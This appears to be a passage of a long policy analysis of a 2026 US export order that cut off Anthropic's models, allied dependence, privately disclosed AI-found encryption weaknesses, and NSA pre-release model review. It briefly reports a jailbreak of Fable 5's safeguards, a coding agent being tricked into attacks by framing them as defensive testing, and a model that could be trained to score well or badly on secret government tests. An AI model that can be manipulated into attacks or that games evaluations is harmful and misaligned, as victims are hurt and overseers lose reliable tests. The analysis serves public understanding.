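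It is harder to judge whether Anthropic responded properly on the day. Officials who learn of a jailbreak on a Friday cannot know by that evening whether it is narrow, and a company with a newly launched product has a motive to believe that it is. These reasons would justify a pause of a few days, but they do not explain why the order included Mythos 5, since the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted defenders had Mythos 5. One report suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this claim came from a single source.

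Hostility to Anthropic is at most part of the explanation for the order, since within two weeks officials had also asked OpenAI to limit a release. Some observers did suspect revenge. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other companies' comparable models in the same way.

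To restore access to its product, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, although the company considered the problem minor. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly worse for some customers.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*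 (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some support for that fear in the public record, but no precedent for using the power against every foreigner in every country. The other power allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the department had apparently never used it before. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed the consultation process that the statute requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration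 Regulations*, 2026).

Both powers apply only if something is exported, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might want to control.

| What the government controls | What a foreigner would receive | Whom the control would affect | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Mostly the developer's own foreign staff | Well |
| Outputs | Particular answers, such as attack code | Users who ask for that kind of help | Arguably, for some answers |
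| Access | The chance to ask the model questions | Every foreign user | Poorly, under the existing rules |

Weights fit best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would not have forced Anthropic to shut anything down. It would mainly have kept the company's foreign researchers away from the model, including some who might have been needed to repair its safeguards.

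The models' outputs are a more promising target for export controls. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. An order covering only such outputs would also have been much narrower, since most people do not use Fable 5 to write attack code.

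The remaining question is whether giving foreigners access to a model counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rule on deemed exports applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote use. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though they sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt.

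The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. If a rival can acquire much of a model's ability by questioning it, the legal distinction between using a model and obtaining it starts to look artificial.

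The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. So the possibility of extracting a technology has not been enough to count as releasing it. In practice, distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so fear of it would justify limits on heavy automated use much more easily than a ban on one Canadian employee asking for help with a contract.

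In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. That rule came closest to serving the Trump administration's purpose, but Trump's officials had rescinded it in May 2025, and it would not have covered access to the models anyway. American sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

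One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the export control statute allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for the court to block. The government had ended the Bernstein encryption case in much the same way, by relaxing a restriction while still claiming the authority to impose it.

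The weakness of the legal theory made little difference in June. Anthropic thought the order was wrong, but a company facing criminal penalties on a Friday night has to obey before it can argue. It had been able to refuse the Pentagon because declining to sell something is not a crime. The Pentagon had also wanted Anthropic to give up limits that the company regarded as part of its purpose, while the Commerce Department wanted a safer product. Dario Amodei had even argued that month that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic's quick compliance therefore does not show that the government could have used the same means to get whatever it wanted.

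### What allies and defenders lost

The order made no exception for the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Many allies had spent months arranging for government departments, banks and companies to use Mythos, and The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that they lost their permissions overnight. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the EU lost that chance within days.

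Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that expertise, though useful to Anthropic, gave Britain no leverage over Washington.

*The Economist* compared the order to the McMahon Act of 1946, in which Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain even though British scientists had contributed to the bomb. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build one itself. The comparison exaggerates the damage, since that break lasted more than a decade and this one less than three weeks. But it does fit the allies' position, because they had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

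The order also reduced the United States government's own access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned that Friday they would lose Mythos 5, which could disrupt some of their work. One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The order was aimed at foreign users, and the NSA employs American citizens, but its analysts lost the model because Anthropic had to turn it off for everyone. If the NSA had held its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, Anthropic could not have switched it off.

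More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had invited to read Amazon's research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Because Anthropic chose her, her opinion is weaker evidence than an independent inquiry would be, but her reasoning is sound. Defenders find flaws, explain them and check that repairs work every day, using much the same skills as attackers.

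The harm is hard to measure because there is no record of the flaws that defenders would have found in June but missed. Organisations that could go back to an older model probably lost little in 18 days. Some of the harm continued after the order ended, and CyberScoop expected the new classifier to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work.

### States that produce no frontier models

A country can be cut off from a tool that its attackers still have. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey examine this problem in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

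An export order binds the supplier and its law-abiding customers, but attackers have other ways to get help. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by pretending the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and succeeded against a few of its targets. Attackers can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released less than five weeks after the order. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

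Kimi K3 did worse than the best closed models in those tests, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. A defender who could use only Fable 5, with its large safety margin, might have got less help on a security task than an attacker running Kimi K3. The attacker's costs are also low. Britain's NCSC found in March that a full attempt by a leading model on a simulated company network cost about £65.

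A dependent state can download Kimi K3 as easily as an attacker can, which limits its disadvantage. Woodward and Rogoyski also think most of the danger is still to come. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a government can fix without a frontier model. For many countries, fixing them is probably a better use of extra money than trying to match Anthropic.

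Matching Anthropic would be extremely expensive. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 each year. Over five years that would multiply the cost by at least

2⁵ = 32

and by as much as 3.5⁵, or about 525. Costs may not grow that fast for so long, but a country that could just afford one frontier model today could not count on affording its successors.

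Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mixture of cheaper protections. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and share resources with their neighbours. Open-weight models also carry a political risk, because most of the best ones are Chinese and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future versions. Copies governments had already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

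Satellite navigation shows how allies may respond to this kind of dependence. Because the United States could deny others the use of GPS, Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Independence in AI would require continual spending, because a frontier model can fall behind in months, while a navigation satellite works for years.

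### Europe's plans and Chavez's rules for a cut-off

In the same month as the order, the European Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Such a package takes far longer than a few days to write, so the cut-off cannot have caused it, but the cut-off gave the Commission a vivid example of that risk.

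The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort services into four levels of assurance. The lowest level would require infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest would require the whole supply chain to be free from interference by countries outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for more sensitive work, which in some cases would mean replacing an American supplier with a European one. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI.

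Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that ownership rules can achieve only part of what Europe wants. A European company may still run American models on American chips with American software updates, and Washington can cut off any of these. Chavez calls this power the kill switch and distinguishes it from the "long arm", the power under American law to compel a company to hand over data it holds abroad. A foreign agency that uses a hosted model to look for flaws could lose the model, and the American government might obtain a record of what the agency had been examining.

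An ally that depends on an American model has to worry about the supplier's decisions as well as Washington's. Chavez cites SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites without a government order.

Chavez proposes that the United States publish rules for restricting foreign access. It would promise to cut off a trusted partner only for specified reasons, such as evading sanctions, stealing model weights or passing technology to banned users. Normally the partner would receive notice, a statement of the legal authority and a chance to fix the problem. The government could move faster in a narrowly defined emergency, but it would have to try lesser measures before a full cut-off, and services such as health care would keep running. If officials were worried about a model rather than a particular country, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the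 problem.

The June order would have failed most of these tests. The administration accused no ally of anything, gave no notice and applied the order to every foreigner at once. But it would surely have claimed an emergency, so much would depend on how tightly the rules defined one and who could challenge that claim.

A more basic difficulty is whether allies can trust the promise. Chavez suggests starting with agreements under an existing programme to promote American AI exports, then putting the rules into law. Until Congress passes that law, a president could abandon the promise overnight and would still have the power to cut allies off. GPS offers a sturdier model. In 2007 the United States committed to building future satellites without the equipment for degrading the civilian signal, so a later president could not simply resume degrading it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to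 give an ally its own copy of the weights. That would protect the ally much better than a promise, but it would also create another copy that someone could steal.

Allies may accept weaker terms because they want access more than independence. Chavez reports that some G7 leaders discussed a special channel for trusted partners after the cut-off, but according to RUSI, the leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not address the order.

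### From one order to a say over customers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI, quoted by Mayer Brown, called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a process under Executive Order 14409. The executive order had set up voluntary government reviews of new models ten days before the Anthropic order.

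No licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI may have complied partly because it had just seen what could happen to a company that did not. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to saying this in July, when he was asked in Congress how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global (2026)). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interdepartmental review, and said the law did not require one.

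By then the administration was reportedly going further. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the customers they admitted to Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz (2026) describes Gold Eagle, the new programme behind this, as a central body that would approve partners before each release. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's anonymous sources disagreed. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can be afraid to refuse even when it is legally free to do so.

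Even after the export controls ended, Anthropic did not act as though it could choose its customers alone. When it announced their end on 30 June, it was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. It also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order.

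A list of approved organisations lets the government cut off access more precisely than a ban on foreigners does. In June Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality within hours, but it could easily give a model to the organisations named in an annex. If the government approves customers from the start, it can later remove one bank or one ally without affecting the others. A selective cut-off harms the United States much less than turning a model off for everyone, so the threat is more believable. Although allies lost far more in June, they may therefore have more to fear from Gold Eagle than from another order like that one.

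RUSI also identifies a risk for the companies. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and one that has just been through a public fight is poorly placed to refuse. Developers may also hesitate to complain about the process because being a trusted supplier has commercial value. The public sees very little of these negotiations. Members of Congress from both parties criticised BIS at Kessler's hearing, and the committee's senior Democrat objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

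### What the government could not do by order

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not the companies, will decide when a model is too dangerous. The order is good evidence for this in the case of hosted models from American companies. Within hours of receiving a letter with a doubtful legal basis, Anthropic turned off a product used around the world. The same letter would not have cut off access to Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published its weights.

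Even with a hosted model, the government could only stop the product. The order gave it no copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and no ability to improve them. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and Anthropic's staff trained the classifier that blocked it. The government's part was to test the result, which is valuable but requires a model to test. During the shutdown, some NSA analysts had to work without a tool that another part of the government had made unavailable, and getting it back depended on the company.

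The 18 days were also too short to show any longer-term harm. Foreign customers can't replace a supplier in less than three weeks, and companies don't move their research abroad that quickly. If governments and businesses outside the United States buy fewer American models over the next few years, the firms will have less money for the research that the NSA now partly relies on. The order may have little effect on those customers' choices, especially if American models stay well ahead. But each further cut-off would give them another reason to accept a weaker model if nobody can cut off their access to it.

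## Who learns of a weakness first and who is told

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model's existence was public. Officials cannot restrict or use a discovery they have not heard about. Starting that summer, AI companies privately told the government that their models were making fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The public found out in December but did not learn which ciphers were affected.

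### The encryption disclosures of late 2026

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google took their cryptography results to the NSA and CAISI. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

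In the second half of November, some people falsely claimed on social media that AI had broken RSA, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result about something else, as Martin reported. On 30 November Anthropic published its four papers on lattice cryptography. They didn't threaten any cryptography in use, and for two days they seemed to explain the rumours.

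On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the ciphers and signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use (NSA, 2026). In a second statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, endorsed the advice that night. British officials then confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, according to reports collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

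The fullest account from the finders is a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly, consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and decided to withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

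The government therefore learned of these discoveries because two companies chose to tell it. Some other companies heard before the public did. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but could not share all the details. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Cryptographers who speak out risk losing access to the biggest news of their careers.

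The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, just as it knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics did. If so, it learned nothing new about the mathematics from the companies, but it lost control over who else knew.

### What the NSA asked for and on what authority

The NSA asked nothing of AI developers in its public warning, but it made several requests in private. Geo News reports that, besides requesting the pause, the agency had sent the companies draft rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would get a "first look" at important findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

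Neither VandeHei nor Reuters names a law behind the pause. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, so a discovery a company made with its own model on its own computers would not normally qualify. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the law treats them as secret whoever produces them. Admiral Inman wanted a similar law for cryptography in the late 1970s but could not get one.

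The proposed rules might partly fill this gap. If researchers held clearances and worked under an agreement with the NSA, the government would have a better claim to control their findings. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it.

Until then the pause is voluntary, though the companies had seen in June what Washington could do to a developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". A formal ban on publishing would be open to the free-speech argument that Bernstein made in the 1990s, while the pause leaves a court little to rule on. The pause also goes further than the voluntary review of papers that began around 1980, because it stops the research itself.

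VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime". He approves of it as proactive. He may be right, but outsiders cannot judge without knowing which models the government stopped and why.

Soghoian, quoted by Reuters, objects that foreign companies will do the research that Americans are not allowed to do: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead if Chinese researchers were working on the same problems, which nobody has shown publicly.

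The case for a pause is stronger if the pause is short. An attack that nobody has fully worked out is harder to steal, and everyone needs time to replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own migration, once several years away, to the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and utilities will surely take longer.

### How agencies decide about flaws they find themselves

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose the flaws they discover or keep them secret. The process grew out of a working group that the George W. Bush administration set up in 2008, as Ambastha recounts. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision, and the NSA's offensive and defensive teams have opposing stakes. The White House defended the process in 2017 by citing the need to keep "some select capability" for use against very capable opponents.

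The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the rules, which favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The main steps are:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat alerts the other members, which include the CIA and the departments of Commerce, State and Homeland Security. They say whether they have a stake and whether they agree.
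3. If they disagree, their experts look for a compromise. Failing that, a board of members decides by majority vote.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

Flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go first to the NSA, which has the most to gain from keeping them, and the agency then submits them itself.

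The VEP is a policy for federal departments and agencies, so it does not bind a private finder. Anthropic could have published its discovery, told only the makers of affected products or said nothing. Once it told the NSA, the agency knew of a new weakness, so the process might have applied to the agency's own decision about disclosure. But a vote for secrecy could not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to stay silent. The VEP charter also allows agreements with private partners to limit what the agencies disclose, so a company that insists on confidentiality can stop them from telling the public about a flaw.

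The VEP is better suited to a flaw in one company's software than to a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher. Microsoft can fix Windows and send out an update, but no single company can fix a cipher that thousands of products use.

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) argues that the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws lacks accountability, transparency and public trust. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since released its first public count, reporting that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many flaws agencies still withhold, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed.

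Keeping flaws secret can do great harm. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) illustrates this with the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which both spread with the help of a Windows exploit that the NSA had built and lost to thieves. But on 14 January 2020 the agency announced that it had reported a serious flaw in Windows 10 that would have let attackers decipher web traffic and disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's. Loomis and Scott (2021), in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, call this announcement unusual, so it is weak evidence of what the agency generally does.

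### The clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds

In 2026 the US government also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the response to flaws that AI finds. It is needed partly because several companies' models will often find the same mistake when they examine the same popular program, and the few volunteers who maintain that program may receive many reports of it. A clearinghouse can match the reports, pick out the urgent ones and time the announcement so that every affected software maker has a fix ready.

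The value of vulnerability reports to defenders depends on who may read them before fixes are released. A list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to a foreign spy, and also to the part of the NSA that breaks into computers. Companies will have less reason to report quickly if they suspect that an agency will exploit a flaw while their customers wait for a fix.

Whether the clearinghouse had any role in the encryption episode is not public. The NSA's warning and the two companies' statement do not mention it, and VandeHei describes the companies dealing with the NSA and CAISI. Its absence from those accounts would not be surprising, since a weakness in mathematics needs to be handled differently from a software bug.

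### Whether private discovery leads to more disclosure

Companies have published weaknesses that an agency might have kept secret. Anthropic announced its attack on HAWK while NIST was still considering the scheme, in time to stop people from adopting it. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret. An AI company has reason to publish because it doesn't intercept foreign messages, relies on the same ciphers as its customers, and gets good publicity when its model finds something that experts had missed.

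But the weaknesses Anthropic published were harmless. Nobody depended on HAWK, and nobody could run the attacks on seven-round AES or on ML-KEM. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that people do rely on, they told the government and withheld the details, which was probably sensible because nobody can replace the internet's cryptography in a week. Anthropic's publications are therefore little evidence of how a company will treat a dangerous finding.

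A better argument for disclosure is that two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month that somebody else finds a particular weakness. The chance that it stays secret for a year is then

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89,

or 89 percent. If the monthly chance is 10 percent, it falls to 0.9¹², or 28 percent. These rates are only illustrations, but every additional group with a strong model should raise the real one. An agency that hopes to exploit a weakness for ten years then has less to gain by keeping it, while the users it leaves exposed are in more danger.

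The two discoveries may not be quite as independent as they look, because researchers at rival companies read the same papers, move between employers and hear the same rumours. In their joint statement, the two companies did not specify whether they had found the same weakness. They also withheld the dates and methods, which an outsider would need to estimate how quickly a third group might follow.

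### What a supplier learns about the agency it serves

An agency that sends its questions to a company's computers reveals something about its targets, and its later requests may show whether it broke into them.

The company can learn a lot even if it never reads the requests. It has to track how much each customer uses to bill them. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million tokens sent, a jump in a customer's daily charge from $25,000 to $250,000 means its usage has grown from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion, which might mark the start of a large operation. Misuse classifiers reveal even more because they flag the requests that most resemble attacks, so a log of an intelligence agency's flagged requests would list some of its most sensitive work.

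A supplier also sees requests from more than one customer. If an agency is exploiting a flaw and the software's maker asks the same model about the same code, the supplier could work out that the maker is about to discover the flaw.

Engineers who work on site to help an agency use a model, as Anthropic's reportedly did at the NSA, learn which jobs the model does badly and what the agency wants from the next version. A security clearance makes it a crime for them to pass on classified details, but they still know the agency's priorities when they design the next product.

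An agency can choose among several arrangements, and each has a price.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can still learn | Drawback for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Requests, answers, times and volumes | Its targets may be visible |
| Hosted service with a promise not to keep content | Times and volumes | It has to trust the promise |
| Closed model on computers the supplier cannot see into | What staff on site see, and what the agency asks for next | It has to test and install each new version |
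| Work split among several suppliers | A part of the work each | More companies know something |
| Open-weight model on the agency's own computers | Almost nothing | The model is weaker |

The Pentagon is an exceptionally large customer, and it got a closed model, Claude Gov, whose supplier could not see its requests. A small country's intelligence service may have to accept the ordinary hosted service.

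Unlike the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK, a company that hosts a model for an agency could know what the agency is looking for before the agency finds it.

### What overseers can reach when both sides want secrecy

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes why security agencies' use of AI is generally hard to oversee. Classification hides what the agencies do, and the AI systems are themselves hard to understand, even for an inspector who has access to classified information. When a private company supplies the system, commercial confidentiality makes both problems worse.

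The public can learn the least. The Freedom of Information Act covers the records of federal agencies but not of companies, and it exempts classified information and confidential business information. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. After hackers in China broke into Google, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA in 2010 for records of its dealings with the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. A request today for the agency's letters to Anthropic about encryption would probably fail too. The agency has acknowledged the companies' disclosures, so it might find it harder to deny that such letters exist, but it could still refuse to release them.

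The NSA's inspector general can read classified files and demand documents from a company. But the inspector would need cryptographers who could assess the discovery to judge whether a pause was justified, and most of those who know about it work for the NSA or the companies. Many of the inspector's reports also stay classified.

American law requires the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but officials could argue that asking a company to stop its own research is not an intelligence activity. Members who learn of such a request generally cannot tell voters, although Senator Warner spoke publicly about Mythos and the classified networks. In August 2026, lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As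 AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argued that technology companies can do some of the overseers' work because they can push back and they know things about secret programmes that the public does not. Anthropic pushed back when it took the Pentagon to court. This kind of oversight works much less well when the company and the agency agree on what to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI were deciding with the government what to disclose, and the public learned from anonymous sources in the press who had requested the pause.

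### What hints and official statements can support

Official statements from early December are easy to misread. The NSA's release described a "significant threat", while the three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread" one. Both could be true of an attack that is still too expensive for most opponents. NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic". Soghoian points out that this appears to mean the published lattice papers, so the statement did not explain the private discoveries. Yet CAISI, which is part of NIST, had reportedly heard about those discoveries months earlier.

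Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the NSA's advice. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency told operators of sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the agency's choices that somebody had found a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. Prince advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

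These clues fit together fairly well, but they may not be independent. Schneier's source could have been repeating someone else's deduction, and Prince may just have been cautious. The government also had not approved the methods on the NSA's list for those systems, which is reason enough to remove them. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

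Even a correct report that P-256 is "broken" would leave the danger unclear, because cryptographers use the word for any attack that beats the expected difficulty. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so an attack of 2¹¹⁰ steps and one of 2⁸⁰ would both count as breaks. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 41 million years for the first and two weeks for the second.

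Such claims get exaggerated as people repeat them. The NSA wrote of discoveries that "impact the security" of some systems, but Tangermann (2026) carried the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, a claim the agency never made. Experts whom Geller consulted the same day for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

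Most of the people talking also had something to gain. Tangermann reports that Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10 percent after the warning and Anthropic's by more than 5 percent. Reuters' sources described researchers frustrated by the pause, and frustrated researchers have a reason to stress its drawbacks. The NSA has a reason to conceal what it already knew.

The weaknesses almost certainly exist, since two rival companies, three American agencies and British officials have all acknowledged them. We won't know how serious they are until cryptographers outside the arrangement can examine them. That can take a long time, as it did with DES, whose design rules outsiders waited about twenty years to see.

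## What follows for safety regulation

The NSA, which learned of the encryption weaknesses before the public did, also has the main say in which new AI models the US government should examine before release. President Trump gave it that job on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which prints the order, describes the procedure:

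1. The NSA and several other agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will have early access, so that these can protect critical infrastructure.

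The order adds that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government for ignoring it.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days for review. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones at security work, 14 days is about 8 percent of that lead, 30 days is about 17 percent and 90 days is about 50 percent. A developer can keep training its next model during the review, so the wait need not slow its research. But partners such as banks and power companies have to wait too, because they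 get access only after the government's 30 days.

### The framework that officials kept private

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in early August and decided not to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports some of its contents, based on people who knew about the briefing and on other press reports. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models for review when they are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the company's own staff have limited access.

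The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Some American companies that publish weights fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that officials did not brief may also choose not to take part because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

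The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has published some of the best evidence on what frontier models can do, but it could not produce such evidence before a release if American rules denied it access to the models.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. Those dangers do not explain why the public is not allowed to see the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the criteria for choosing partners.

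The NSA wants to extend the scheme. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

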